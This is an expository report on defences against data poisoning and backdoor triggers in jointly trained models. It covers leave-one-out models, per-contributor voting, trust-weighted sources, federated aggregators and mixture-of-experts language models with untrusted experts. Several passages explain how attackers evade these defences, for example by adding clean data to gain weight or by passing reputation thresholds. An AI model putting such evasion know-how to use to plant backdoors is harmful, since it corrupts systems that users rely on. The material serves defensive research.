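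An attacker can also get a trigger to the model through somebody else, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign that a passing car then photographs. The car's model was trained on the attacker's data, and indexing helps only when attackers send in their own triggered pictures.

The defence also harms honest contributors. The owner of the old camera gets the one model that has never trained on that camera's pictures, and the contributor who calls pickups "automobile" gets a model that calls them "truck". Such losses would not show up in these tests, because the private datasets were slices of one uniform collection. Datta and colleagues suspect that this uniformity kept clean accuracy high, and expect that accuracy might be lower where contributors differ more.

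For services without accounts, they suggest comparing each query with every private dataset and leaving out the most similar one, but they did not test this. The method would probably make the camera problem worse, because a grainy, bluish photograph from anybody would lead the defender to drop the data that could help classify it. Even with known accounts, indexing takes a lot of computation, because a hundred contributors require a hundred models, each trained on nearly the whole joint dataset.

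### Averaging the leave-one-out models

Agent subspace, which Datta and Shadbolt presented at a workshop at ICML, another machine-learning conference, tries to keep the benefit of indexing without having to know who is asking. The defender again trains one set of weights per contributor, θ₁ to θ_N, each on everybody else's data. All N start from the same point and train in parallel, and an extra term in the loss pulls them together:

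L(θᵢ) = (1/|x|) Σ (f(θᵢ; x) − y)² + (β/(N − 1)) Σ cos(θᵢ, θⱼ).

The first sum runs over the |x| photographs in a batch and measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The second runs over the other contributors' weights θⱼ, where cos is the cosine distance between two sets of weights, which is zero when they point in the same direction, and β is 0.05. To classify a photograph, the defender mixes the weights into a single set, Σ αᵢθᵢ. The defender can use the centre, where all the αᵢ are equal, or draw 1,000 random mixtures and combine their answers. Datta and Shadbolt report that both give similar accuracy on true labels.

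Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, because each network may store the same feature in a different place. Starting the networks from the same point and adding a term that pulls them together keeps them aligned. With five attackers, accuracy on true labels fell from 55.0% to 13.5% when the networks started from different random points, and to 15.1% when the extra term pushed them apart instead.

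The 2022 results below are for CIFAR-10, with triggers covering 40% of each poisoned photograph. Each cell gives the figures for 2, 5 and 10 attackers.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% / 28.5% / 21.0% | 12.5% / 13.5% / 11.5% |
| Backdoor adversarial training (20 triggers) | 10.0% / 7.7% / 9.9% | 37.5% / 41.5% / 8.5% |
| Agent augmentation (200 triggers) | 6.0% / 7.5% / 10.0% | 24.5% / 36.5% / 34.9% |
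| Agent indexing | 5.5% / 9.0% / 10.4% | 32.0% / 49.5% / 55.8% |
| Agent subspace | 5.1% / 3.4% / 10.1% | 48.5% / 55.0% / 62.9% |
| Activation clustering | 10.7% / 9.4% / 9.1% | 43.0% / 45.0% / 44.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.0% / 0.1% / 3.7% | 9.3% / 10.6% / 10.9% |
| Fast geometric ensembles | 0.0% / 0.0% / 8.0% | 9.0% / 10.0% / 32.0% |
| Deep ensembles | 50.0% / 20.0% / 10.0% | 8.0% / 11.0% / 10.0% |

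Agent subspace has the highest accuracy on true labels in every column of this table, but its lead over methods that ignore identity varies. With five attackers, CutMix reached 52.6% in the same experiments, only 2.4 points behind. With two attackers, indexing was also beaten by activation clustering, which sorts each class's photographs by their activations inside the network and removes a suspicious cluster. Planting 200 triggers instead of 20 did not bring a consistent gain. The drop from 41.5% to 8.5% in the row for 20 triggers looks more like a failed training run than a property of the method.

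The bottom three rows are a good reason to report both measures. With spectral signatures, a filter that removes the photographs whose internal representations stand out most, the attackers' success rate is close to zero, but accuracy on true labels is only about 10%, which is chance. Random guessing would also have given each attacker 10%, so a score of zero suggests that the model gave nearly every triggered photograph the same label, one that no attacker had chosen. The filter also cannot have removed the backdoors by deleting the poisoned photographs, because with ten attackers there were thousands of them and it removed only the 50 highest-scoring photographs, perhaps in each class.

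The pattern is even clearer for deep ensembles, which combine several independently trained networks. Their standard deviations are 50, 40 and 30 points, exactly what results when one attacker succeeds every time and all the others fail. A model that always outputs "ship" on triggered photographs would produce these numbers if one attacker's target was "ship".

The results at the top of the table call for caution for other reasons too. The experiments use the same very small network as the CutMix tests and at most ten attackers. Datta and Shadbolt trained the subspace for 5,000 epochs, while the ordinary network stopped after about 30, so some of the advantage may come from longer training. They also plot results for a much larger network (ResNet-50), for images of house numbers, and for private datasets restyled after different paintings. The subspace stays near the best corner of those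 plots, although other defences sometimes do slightly better. In the separate test at full trigger density, the subspace classifies 46.1% of triggered photographs correctly, which is even harder to believe than CutMix's result in that test.

### Why averaging should not work, and the proof that it does

With ten contributors, nine of the ten leave-one-out models have trained on any given attacker's trigger. Indexing selects the one that has not, while agent subspace averages all ten, so the backdoor should survive the averaging.

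Another of Datta and Shadbolt's variations suggests that leaving contributors out is not what stops the attacks. They trained each set of weights only on its own contributor's data, poison included, and kept the pull. With five attackers, attack success was 4.8%, close to the 3.4% of the standard version. Accuracy on true labels fell from 55.0% to 35.8%, but each set of weights had far less data to learn from.

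The proof sketch doesn't settle the matter. It uses the linear model f(x) = θx and treats labels as numbers. Let xᵢ be a photograph with contributor i's trigger, y its true label and y′ the attacker's. The weights θᵢ have learned the backdoor, so θᵢxᵢ is about y′. The weights θⱼ belong to another contributor and still give about y. Mixing the two in proportions α and 1 − α should, according to the sketch, bring the output closer to the true label as α approaches 1. But the output of the mixture is

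(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ)xᵢ = αy′ + (1 − α)y,

which approaches the attacker's label. At α = 1 the mixture is the poisoned model itself.

The algorithm also differs from the proof in that it trains θᵢ without contributor i's data. This swaps the roles, so α near 1 does give the true label. But the defender would have to know which contributor to favour, as in agent indexing. With equal weights and N contributors, the same linear model gives y/N + (N − 1)y′/N, which is nearer to the attacker's label when N is above two. If agent subspace works, it works for a reason the linear model leaves out, such as interference among the backdoors within the averaged network.

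### One contributor, one vote

The proof for voting is easier to check. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based on the item itself; for images, the rule uses the sum of the pixel values. All k models vote on a photograph's label, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of classes. Adding or removing one item changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

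Their guarantee is measured in items. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, it holds for at least half of the test photographs against up to nine insertions or deletions, and altering a photograph counts as one of each. The attacker with a hundred yellow squares far exceeds that limit. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) points out that a single dishonest contributor can poison any number of its own items, so a limit on items does not protect against such a contributor.

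The remedy is to split the data by contributor. Suppose 25 contributors' models vote on a photograph of a pickup, 17 for "truck" and 8 for "automobile". One dishonest contributor can at worst move one vote from "truck" to "automobile", which narrows the gap by two. Levine and Feizi's formula for the number of changes that the result withstands is

⌊(17 − 8 − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. Both cases give 4. After four changed votes the count is 13 to 12 and "truck" still wins, while a fifth could reverse it.

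The defender can apply this to the observed votes, which already include those of dishonest contributors. If up to four contributors were dishonest, the answer would have been the same had they supplied honest data. This holds whether they changed labels, planted triggers or coordinated their attack, and whether or not the triggers look alike. A backdoor exists only in the models of the contributors who planted it, because the other models' training data never contained the trigger. However, the guarantee does not ensure that the answer is correct. If most honest models are wrong about a photograph, it protects the wrong answer.

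It also counts accounts, not people, so someone who registers five times can exceed the limit in the example. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who uses one powerful computer to simulate many fake smartphones. Its method assigns contributors to groups by user ID, which stays fixed after registration, and trains one model per group. This prevents an attacker from moving an existing account to another group, but not from opening more accounts. With 1,000 contributors in 500 groups, the method could guarantee 81% accuracy on handwritten digits even if 100 contributors were dishonest, whatever the attack.

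### When honest voters disagree

Each model trains on only a small part of the data, which makes the vote less accurate, as in Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10.

| Parts | Photographs per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% |

If each part came from one contributor, the guarantee for 50 parts would hold against nine dishonest contributors on half of the photographs. A single network trained on everything exceeds 90% accuracy, so the defender would give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. Some loss may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partitioned voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the voters use the learning method that needs the least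 data.

Those parts were close to random samples, but real contributors' data are not. If four more honest contributors labelled pickups "automobile", the vote in the example would be 13 to 12, and a single dishonest contributor could reverse it. If four voters instead had old cameras and mistook the pickup for a ship, the vote would be 13 to 8 with four votes elsewhere, and the result would withstand two dishonest contributors. So an honest vote that moves to the runner-up reduces the margin as much as a dishonest one does, and one that moves to a third label reduces it half as much.

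Label shift can do still more damage. If a contributor has photographed only ships, their model labels every image "ship". If only five of the 25 contributors have supplied photos of deer, "deer" can receive at most five votes. Among the other twenty votes, at least three must go to the same wrong label, so even in the best case the result can withstand only one dishonest contributor.

Cao, Jia and Gong reduce the problem by training each model on several contributors chosen at random, which gives it a more balanced view. But one dishonest contributor then reaches several models. If m of n contributors are dishonest and each model uses k, the share of models with at least one dishonest contributor is

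1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 20 dishonest contributors out of 1,000, the share is 2% when each model uses one contributor and about 18% when it uses ten. With groups of ten and 500 models, they could guarantee 88% accuracy on handwritten digits against 20 dishonest contributors.

They then made the contributors differ more, by sending 90% of the images of each digit, instead of 50%, to one tenth of the contributors. The guaranteed accuracy dropped to 83%, even with only ten dishonest contributors, half as many as before. That is still high, but handwritten digits are easy to learn from few examples. In a test on smartphone motion data from 30 real people, the guaranteed accuracy had fallen to zero by nine dishonest contributors.

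The voting models could be more accurate if they shared part of what they learn. Levine and Feizi let all their models use features learned from the photographs without their labels, and with the data split into 50 parts, the vote's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%. That version guards only against changed labels, because a photograph with a trigger in it would influence the features that every model uses. Sharing features is therefore safe only if they are learned from data that the attackers could not tamper with.

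### Language models with removable contributors

Some recent language models have this arrangement, with a public foundation and a separate part for each contributor. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), start from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on public text. Each data owner copies some of its layers and trains the copy on private text, next to the frozen original. Only the trained copy, called an expert, leaves the owner's premises, together with a vector rᵢ that describes what kind of text it suits. To combine the experts, Ai2 stacks these vectors into a router. For each piece of text x, the router computes a score rᵢ · x for every expert, selects the highest-scoring few and adds up their outputs:

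y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ Mᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ(x) is expert i's output and the softmax turns the scores into weights. This happens separately in each layer.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners, whose data included news, computer code and Reddit posts. The resulting model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When they removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

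This is useful against poisoning once the defender knows whom to suspect, because the defender can then delete that contributor's expert without retraining anything. It would also make agent indexing take much less compute, because the defender could switch off the expert of whoever is asking instead of training a hundred models. Optional fine-tuning of the router weakens the separation slightly, since it adjusts all the vectors while every expert is present.

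Being able to remove an expert does not protect the model from a harmful one while it is still included. The main experiments include no dishonest owner. The design adds up the experts' outputs and has no equivalent of a majority vote, so one expert with a large enough output can outweigh the other three that are active. Owners also train their own routing vectors. An owner who doubles the length of rᵢ doubles the expert's score wherever that score is positive, and could draw in text unrelated to its own data. The defender could require all vectors to have the same length, but it still could not inspect the private text for triggers. Kim, Na and colleagues warn in *MOEVIL* that adding a capable but untrusted expert to such a mixture is a significant safety risk.

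The later paper *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety one at a time. The safety expert raised the model's score on HarmBench, a test of how it handles harmful requests, from 62.8 to 90.0. Since one expert can change the whole model's behaviour this much, a dishonest contributor might use one to make it worse by as much. The experts also interfered with one another without any attack. After the mathematics expert was added, the model scored 40.0 on a mathematics test, but this fell to 31.6 once the other three had joined.

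Other successors address different problems. *FlexMoRE* (2026) combines experts of different sizes to save computation. *MetaMoE* (2026) addresses a privacy leak in FlexOlmo, whose router starts from an average of numerical representations of an owner's private data. MetaMoE blends that average with one from public data before sharing it. This protects honest owners, but it also makes the average less useful for checking whether an expert matches the data its owner claims to have, and a defender could use few other clues for that check.

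## Weighting contributors by their distance from trusted data

A defender who can read the private datasets can compare each one with a small dataset they collected or checked themselves. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used this comparison to weight each contributor, so that data resembling the trusted set count for more in training and data that look corrupted count for little or nothing. Unlike agent indexing, this produces a single model, and the defender does not need to know who sent a query.

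The method works well against private datasets that are bad throughout, but much less well against backdoors, because altering a hundred of two thousand photographs hardly changes how a dataset compares with clean data.

### Measuring the distance

Let Sᵢ be contributor i's private dataset and S_T the trusted reference dataset. Any classifier h has an error rate on each, errᵢ(h) and err_T(h). The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two error rates that any classifier in a chosen class H shows:

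d(Sᵢ, S_T) = max over h in H of |errᵢ(h) − err_T(h)|.

H contains the classifiers the defender might end up with, such as all linear ones. If a contributor labels every photograph "bird", a classifier that always outputs "bird" makes no mistakes on that dataset. It gets about 90% of the reference photographs wrong, so the discrepancy is at least about 0.9. A faint tint in the contributor's photographs doesn't increase the discrepancy if no classifier in H responds to it. More general distance measures would count the tint, and they are hard to estimate from small samples.

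The defender cannot try every classifier, but can train just one when the problem has two classes. The defender flips every label in the private dataset, merges the result with the reference dataset and trains a classifier on the mixture. The discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two parts. If the two datasets agree, the mixture contains the same kinds of picture with opposite labels. A classifier that does better on one part then does worse on the other, so the error rates add up to about 1 and the discrepancy is near 0. If the contributor had reversed all its labels, the flip corrects them, so the classifier fits both parts well and the discrepancy is close to 1.

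With only 100 reference items, some classifier will tell the datasets apart by chance, so the estimate will be above zero even for a faultless contributor. The estimate can also be too low, because finding the best classifier exactly is too slow in practice and an approximate search can miss the largest gap.

Contributors who cannot share their data could calculate the discrepancy themselves. A dishonest contributor would report a low number, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using protected hardware that ensures the calculation is done correctly. Even then, a contributor might calculate the discrepancy on one dataset and train on another.

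### From a bound to a set of weights

The defender gives contributor i a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and trains the classifier ĥ that minimises Σ αᵢ errᵢ(h). Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + 4 Σ αᵢRᵢ + 2 Σ αᵢdᵢ + 6M √(ln(4/δ)/2) √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ).

Here ε_T is the expected loss on new data like the reference data, h\* is the best classifier in H, dᵢ is contributor i's true discrepancy, mᵢ is its number of items, and M is the largest possible loss. Rᵢ measures how well the classifiers in H can fit random labels on contributor i's items. The discrepancy term has a factor of 2 because the proof moves from the reference distribution to the weighted data and back, and each move adds the discrepancy once. The last term grows when the weights concentrate on few items.

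To choose the weights, they leave out Rᵢ, estimate dᵢ from the data and minimise

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ).

The first term favours contributors whose data resembles the reference data, and the second favours spreading the weight in proportion to each contributor's amount of data. The balance between them is set by λ, which was chosen by cross-validation on the reference data.

The paper leaves out Rᵢ on the grounds that it is about the same for every contributor. That is reasonable when all private datasets have the same size, as in the paper's experiments, but the usual bounds on Rᵢ shrink as 1/√mᵢ. When sizes differ, leaving out Rᵢ probably gives small datasets too much weight.

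Calculus gives the solution in a simple form:

αᵢ ∝ mᵢ × max(0, μ − dᵢ),

where μ is the number that makes Σ mᵢ max(0, μ − dᵢ)² equal to λ². It acts as a cut-off. A contributor whose discrepancy exceeds μ gets no weight, and the others get more weight the larger their datasets are and the further they fall below it.

In a hypothetical example, the first of three contributors has 8,000 slightly shifted items (a discrepancy of 0.10), the second has 500 items that closely match the reference data (0.02), and the third has 8,000 corrupted items (0.50).

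| λ | Large, slightly shifted | Small, matched | Large, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0% |
| 4.4 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| 40 | 87.8% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Very large | 48.5% | 3.0% | 48.5% |

The bound itself corresponds to a λ of about 4.4 when losses lie between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05. The cut-off is then 0.139. Each matched item gets three times the weight of a shifted one, but there are sixteen times as many shifted items, so they still get most of the total weight. The minimised quantity is also 0.139, compared with 0.217 for the small dataset alone and 0.326 for pooling everything. A λ of 1 discards 8,000 fairly good items, and a very large λ amounts to pooling.

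### Reviews and animals

In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. They used each of 957 products in turn as the target, with 100 of its reviews as the reference dataset. The other 956 products served as the contributors, with 100 reviews each.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Weighting | 28.9% |
| Standardising each product's data, then pooling | 29.8% |
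| Reference reviews only | 30.1% |
| Pooling everything | 31.2% |
| Medians of separately trained models | 32.5% to 32.9% |

Weighting performed best, but the 95,600 extra reviews lowered the error by only 1.2 points compared with using the 100 trusted ones alone. The second-best method was a simple form of harmonisation, which rescales each product's data to the same mean and spread.

In the second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert split photographs of animals into 60 datasets of 500, kept one as the reference and deliberately corrupted between 10 and 59 of the others. There were six kinds of corruption: giving every item the same label, shuffling the labels, shuffling the features, blurring the pictures, adding dead pixels, and swapping red with blue. The classifiers had to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black.

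They counted a clear win when the gap between two methods' mean errors exceeded the sum of their standard deviations over 100 runs. This test is strict, so methods that tie may still differ slightly. Each cell of the table adds up their counts over 3,570 comparisons, covering all attributes, corruptions and numbers of corrupted datasets.

| Altered share of each corrupted dataset | Clear wins over pooling | Clear wins over reference data only |
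|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 92% |

Weighting did very well when the corruption was complete, and it did not need an honest majority. With 50 of the 59 contributors corrupted, it clearly beat a robust aggregator, the geometric median of separately trained models, in 504 of 510 cases. With ten corrupted, it clearly beat that aggregator in only 32.

The bottom row, where a fifth of each corrupted dataset was bad, is more relevant to backdoors. There, weighting clearly beat pooling in four of 3,570 cases. Pooling loses little ordinary accuracy when only a small share of each corrupted dataset is bad, so weighting had little to improve.

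### Comparing contributors with one another

A defender with no trusted data can still compare the contributors with one another, as long as most of them are honest. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) filters contributors this way for classifiers that must be fair as well as accurate. Fairness here means that two groups, such as men and women, receive positive decisions at the same rate.

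FLEA gives every pair of private datasets a dissimilarity score:

D(i, j) = disc(i, j) + disp(i, j) + disb(i, j).

The first part is the discrepancy, this time between two contributors. The second part, the disparity, is defined with unfairness instead of the error rate. A classifier's unfairness on a dataset is the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions, and the disparity is the largest difference in unfairness that any one classifier can show between the two datasets. The defender estimates it by training a classifier to predict a person's group in one dataset and the opposite group in the other. The third part, the disbalance, is the difference between one group's share of the first dataset and its share of the second.

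Suppose there are five contributors, two of them dishonest. For each contributor, the filter sorts its five scores, including a zero for the comparison with itself, and takes the third smallest. It then keeps the three contributors with the lowest values. Suppose also that honest datasets score 0.1 against one another and 0.6 against the dishonest ones, and that the two dishonest datasets are identical. An honest contributor's sorted scores begin 0, 0.1, 0.1, and a dishonest one's begin 0, 0, 0.6, so the filter keeps the three honest contributors. Matching each other doesn't get the dishonest pair through, because their third score has to come from a comparison with an honest contributor. If three contributors were dishonest and submitted identical datasets, their scores would begin 0, 0, 0, and the filter would keep them instead.

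The largest test used 51 state-level census datasets to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each figure below is the worst result across ten kinds of manipulation and one run without manipulation. Fairness is 100% minus the gap between the groups.

| Manipulated datasets | Accuracy: pooled / FLEA / clean data only | Fairness: pooled / FLEA / clean data only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4% / 75.4% / 75.2% | 93.4% / 99.4% / 99.5% |
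| 15 | 72.9% / 75.4% / 75.3% | 80.1% / 99.5% / 99.7% |
| 20 | 71.2% / 75.3% / 75.3% | 73.4% / 99.4% / 99.7% |
| 25 | 58.2% / 74.0% / 75.1% | 73.9% / 94.2% / 99.6% |

This is close to what a defender could achieve by knowing which datasets were clean. But FLEA always keeps about half the contributors, so when five datasets were manipulated, it also discarded at least 20 honest ones. That did not lower average accuracy here, probably because the states are similar to one another.

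Iofinova and colleagues also proved that the filter works when honest contributors differ, as long as the differences are small. The proof requires 18η to be smaller than the smaller group's share of the population, where η is the maximum distance between an honest contributor's distribution and the target (0 for identical, 1 for no overlap). That share is at most a half, so η must be below 0.028. Data from two hospitals with different scanners would almost certainly exceed that limit.

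### What labels of origin are worth

Both methods need to know which contributor supplied each item. Earlier work had shown that if an attacker can corrupt a fraction α of a single dataset, no learning method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), which is 25% for α = 0.2, however much data it has. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proved that this limit disappears if the attacker instead controls a fraction α of the contributors, where α is less than half, and each item is labelled with its contributor. The error then approaches the best possible as the contributors' datasets grow.

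With k honest contributors who supply m items each, the excess error shrinks roughly as

1/√(km) + α/√m.

For 25 contributors with 1,000 items each, five of them dishonest, this gives 0.0071 + 0.0063 = 0.0134, leaving out constants. An honest contributor working alone would get 1/√1,000, or 0.032. So honest contributors gain from pooling their data even when a fifth of all contributors are dishonest.

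The problem is easier partly because the defender knows who contributed which data, and not only because the attacker cannot touch the honest contributors' data. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a defender who first merges all the data and ignores its origin can face an error of more than α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability above 1 in 20. This bound is about 3% for α = 0.2, and larger datasets do not reduce it.

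Their own filter accepts a contributor whose discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold. The threshold comes from the theory and is too high for practical use. With five contributors, 1,000 items each and a linear classifier on 25 features, it is about 1.08. A discrepancy cannot exceed 1, so the filter accepts everybody. In the comparison by Iofinova and colleagues, the filter had almost no effect.

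These guarantees assume that honest contributors draw from the same distribution. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) lets their distributions differ, although one classifier is still best for all of them. Even then, if there are many contributors with few items each and the labels are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate of improvement than it would get from the trusted data alone. In the proof, noisy contributors outnumber good ones by at least three to one. By chance, some noisy contributors supply only items with the same wrong label, and their datasets look exactly as good contributors' datasets would if that label were correct.

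The problem arises in this proof even though every contributor is honest, and having a trusted dataset does not remove it. Either of two things would remove it: even a roughly correct ranking of contributors by usefulness, or a majority of contributors who are close to the target. The majority condition fits with FLEA's requirement.

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, extend the result to private datasets of any size. They conclude that defenders need outside information, such as which datasets are less contaminated. The advice is sensible, but the theorem requires the number of contributors to grow exponentially with the size of their datasets. No real project would have enough contributors for the theorem to apply to private datasets of even a few hundred items.

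### A backdoor that keeps its weight

Neither the six corruptions in the animal experiment nor the ten manipulations in the FLEA tests included a trigger, but a trigger's effect on the discrepancy is limited by how much of the data it alters. Altering a fraction p of a private dataset changes any classifier's error rate on it by at most p, so it raises the discrepancy by at most p. This holds for every class of classifiers, so a larger network would not make the score more sensitive than this.

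The attacker with the yellow square altered 100 of its 2,000 photographs, which adds at most 0.05 to its discrepancy. An honest contributor with unusual data can easily have a higher discrepancy. The table applies the weighting formula, with λ = 4.4, to the five contributors from the start of this report. The discrepancies are invented, except for the attacker's, which is the ordinary contributor's 0.02 plus the fraction of photographs poisoned. In the last column, the attacker adds 8,000 clean photographs, which lowers its discrepancy from 0.07 to 0.03.

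| Contributor | Discrepancy | Weight, attacker sends 2,000 | Weight, attacker sends 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 40.2% | 17.7% |
| Pickups labelled "automobile" | 0.04 | 29.1% | 10.1% |
| Harbour | 0.06 | 18.1% | 2.5% |
| Old camera | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker | 0.07, then 0.03 | 12.6% | 69.6% |

The old camera's owner receives no weight, while the attacker keeps some. In the first case, weighting reduces the effective poisoned share from 1% to 0.63%. In the second, the 100 poisoned photographs would make up 0.56% of an ordinary pool, and weighting raises that to 0.70%. An attacker can therefore gain influence by contributing clean data. Either share is probably enough for a distinctive trigger to work, judging by the tests with ten kinds of trigger in one dataset.

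The theory does not rule this out, because its guarantees concern the error on ordinary data, where the yellow square almost never appears. Iofinova and colleagues call a manipulation "benign" if it barely changes their three measures, and a thin backdoor would usually count as benign. The guarantee for giving each contributor one vote is stronger in this respect, because it also covers photographs with a trigger.

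### When an honest minority loses its weight

The old camera's zero weight could be a mistake even if its discrepancy is accurate, because a dataset can differ from the reference data and still be useful. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the correct answer is "yes" whenever a measurement exceeds 0.5. The reference measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a contributor's are spread evenly between 0 and 2, all with correct labels. A classifier that says "yes" only above 1 is wrong on 50% of the reference items but only 25% of the contributor's, which gives a discrepancy of 0.25, far above the cut-off of 0.139 in the three-contributor example. Yet half of the contributor's items lie between 0 and 1, and their labels show where the boundary is.

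Hanneke and Kpotufe prefer the transfer exponent, ρ. Roughly, n items from a contributor are worth n^(1/ρ) items from the target. If ρ = 1, the contributor's data are as good as target data up to a constant factor. If ρ = 2, 10,000 items are worth about 100. The exponent describes a contributor's usefulness better than discrepancy does, but it depends on the unknown distributions. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no algorithm can always recover even the ranking of contributors from the data.

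Other minority contributors get low weights because the defender's trusted data don't include data like theirs. If a city hospital supplies all the trusted scans, a rural clinic with older patients will get a low weight. The model may then do worse on the clinic's patients, and the defender will not notice if it tests the model only on scans like the hospital's.

One remedy is to use a separate reference dataset and a separate set of weights for each population. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that the best combination of datasets can depend on the target even when one classifier is best for everyone. The review experiment took this approach, with 100 trusted reviews for each product. However, collecting trusted data for every population is expensive. FLEA has no equivalent remedy because its filter favours contributors who resemble the majority.

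*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a different approach, which prepares a model for changes in the proportions of subpopulations. Such methods train for the worst case, so they tend to give more influence to groups the model does badly on. This helps a neglected minority, but it could also increase the influence of a contributor whose labels are wrong.

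### Newer ways to set the weights

Weighting by source is still in use. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), for example, applies a related scheme to the training of generative models. The strongest recent successor drops discrepancy altogether and measures usefulness directly. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a weight of 1 for every item, train a model, and calculate how a tiny change in each weight would have altered the loss L on a trusted dataset. They then update each weight by

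w ← max(0, w − η ∂L/∂w),

where η here is the step size, and repeat. An item that looks unusual but helps the model gains weight, so this method avoids the problem in Hanneke and Kpotufe's example.

One test of the method used reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers to give better answers higher scores. With 155,577 such choices for training and 6,796 trusted examples from science, mathematics and coding, weighting reduced the loss on new examples by 15% compared with equal weights. The loss was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only selects items. The defender can also learn a rule that sets weights from an item's features and apply it to new data or a larger model.

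The method probably has the same weakness against backdoors. A triggered photograph has little effect on the loss for clean trusted data, so its derivative is close to zero and its weight stays near 1. The defender could penalise it only by including triggered examples in the trusted set, which requires knowing the trigger.

*ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) uses the kind of outside information that Hanneke and Xu recommend. Its weights combine four factors: how well an item's effect on training agrees with that of other items, whether somebody has verified the data, the contributor's track record, and the data's age. When the method could not reliably detect corruption item by item, scoring whole contributors brought 1.3 to 5.3 times as much improvement as scoring items. The experiments used only 178 to 32,561 items, and the attackers changed labels instead of planting triggers.

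Simply multiplying the four factors did up to 85% worse than using agreement alone when the outside information was random noise. Zahn and colleagues therefore added safeguards, one of which gives all contributors equal weight if everyone's verification score times their reputation score exceeds 0.35. They suggest a verification score of 0.6 to 0.7 for a verified institution and a reputation score of 0.7 to 0.9 for a good track record. An attacker with both would pass with a product of at least 0.42. If everyone else also passed, the attacker's data would enter training at full weight.

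## Label poisoning when honest contributors already differ

Weighting contributors by their distance from trusted data requires running calculations on their private datasets, which the defender usually can't do in federated learning. Each contributor calculates how to change the shared model to fit its own data better and sends only that change, called an update, to a server. The server combines the updates, adjusts the model and sends it out again, often for hundreds of rounds.

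In the simplest version, an update is a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that gives the direction in which the contributor's loss rises fastest. The server moves the model x a small step γ the other way:

x ← x − γ × (combined gradient).

The obvious way to combine gradients is to take their mean, but one contributor can shift the mean by any amount by sending a large enough value. Robust aggregators such as the median and the trimmed mean limit this. The median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. One extreme value hardly affects the median as long as most contributors are honest, so researchers generally treated the mean as the vulnerable baseline.

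Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that the mean can be safer than robust aggregators when attackers only change labels and honest contributors differ a great deal.

### Six gradients

Suppose a model has one parameter and five honest contributors, whose gradients are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The 10 might come from the harbour contributor, the only one with many ships. The honest mean is 2. A sixth contributor has poisoned labels, and the server doesn't know which of the six it is.

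| Sixth contributor sends | Mean of all six | Median | Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| −1000 | −165 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the mean is off by 0.67 and the median by 2. The poison does not cause the median's error, because the median of the five honest gradients is also 0, which does not reflect the harbour even without an attack.

The mean's error is one sixth of the distance between the poisoned gradient and the honest mean, so it is smaller than the median's as long as the poisoned gradient lies within 12 of the honest mean, between −10 and 14. A contributor who can send −1000 can go far outside that range. Whether the mean does better under label poisoning depends on whether wrong labels alone can push a gradient outside it.

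### How far a wrong label can push

Peng and colleagues define label poisoning as an attack in which some contributors have wrong labels on any fraction of their data but otherwise follow the procedure exactly. The heterogeneity ξ is the largest distance between any honest contributor's gradient and the honest contributors' mean gradient. The disturbance A is the largest distance between any poisoned contributor's gradient and that same mean. In the first row of the six-gradient example, ξ is 8 and A is 4.

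For softmax regression, a linear classifier that gives every class a probability, it's easy to see why A is limited. Let a be a photograph's list of pixel values and p_k the probability that the model gives class k. The gradient for class k is

a × (p_k − 1) if k is the label, and a × p_k otherwise.

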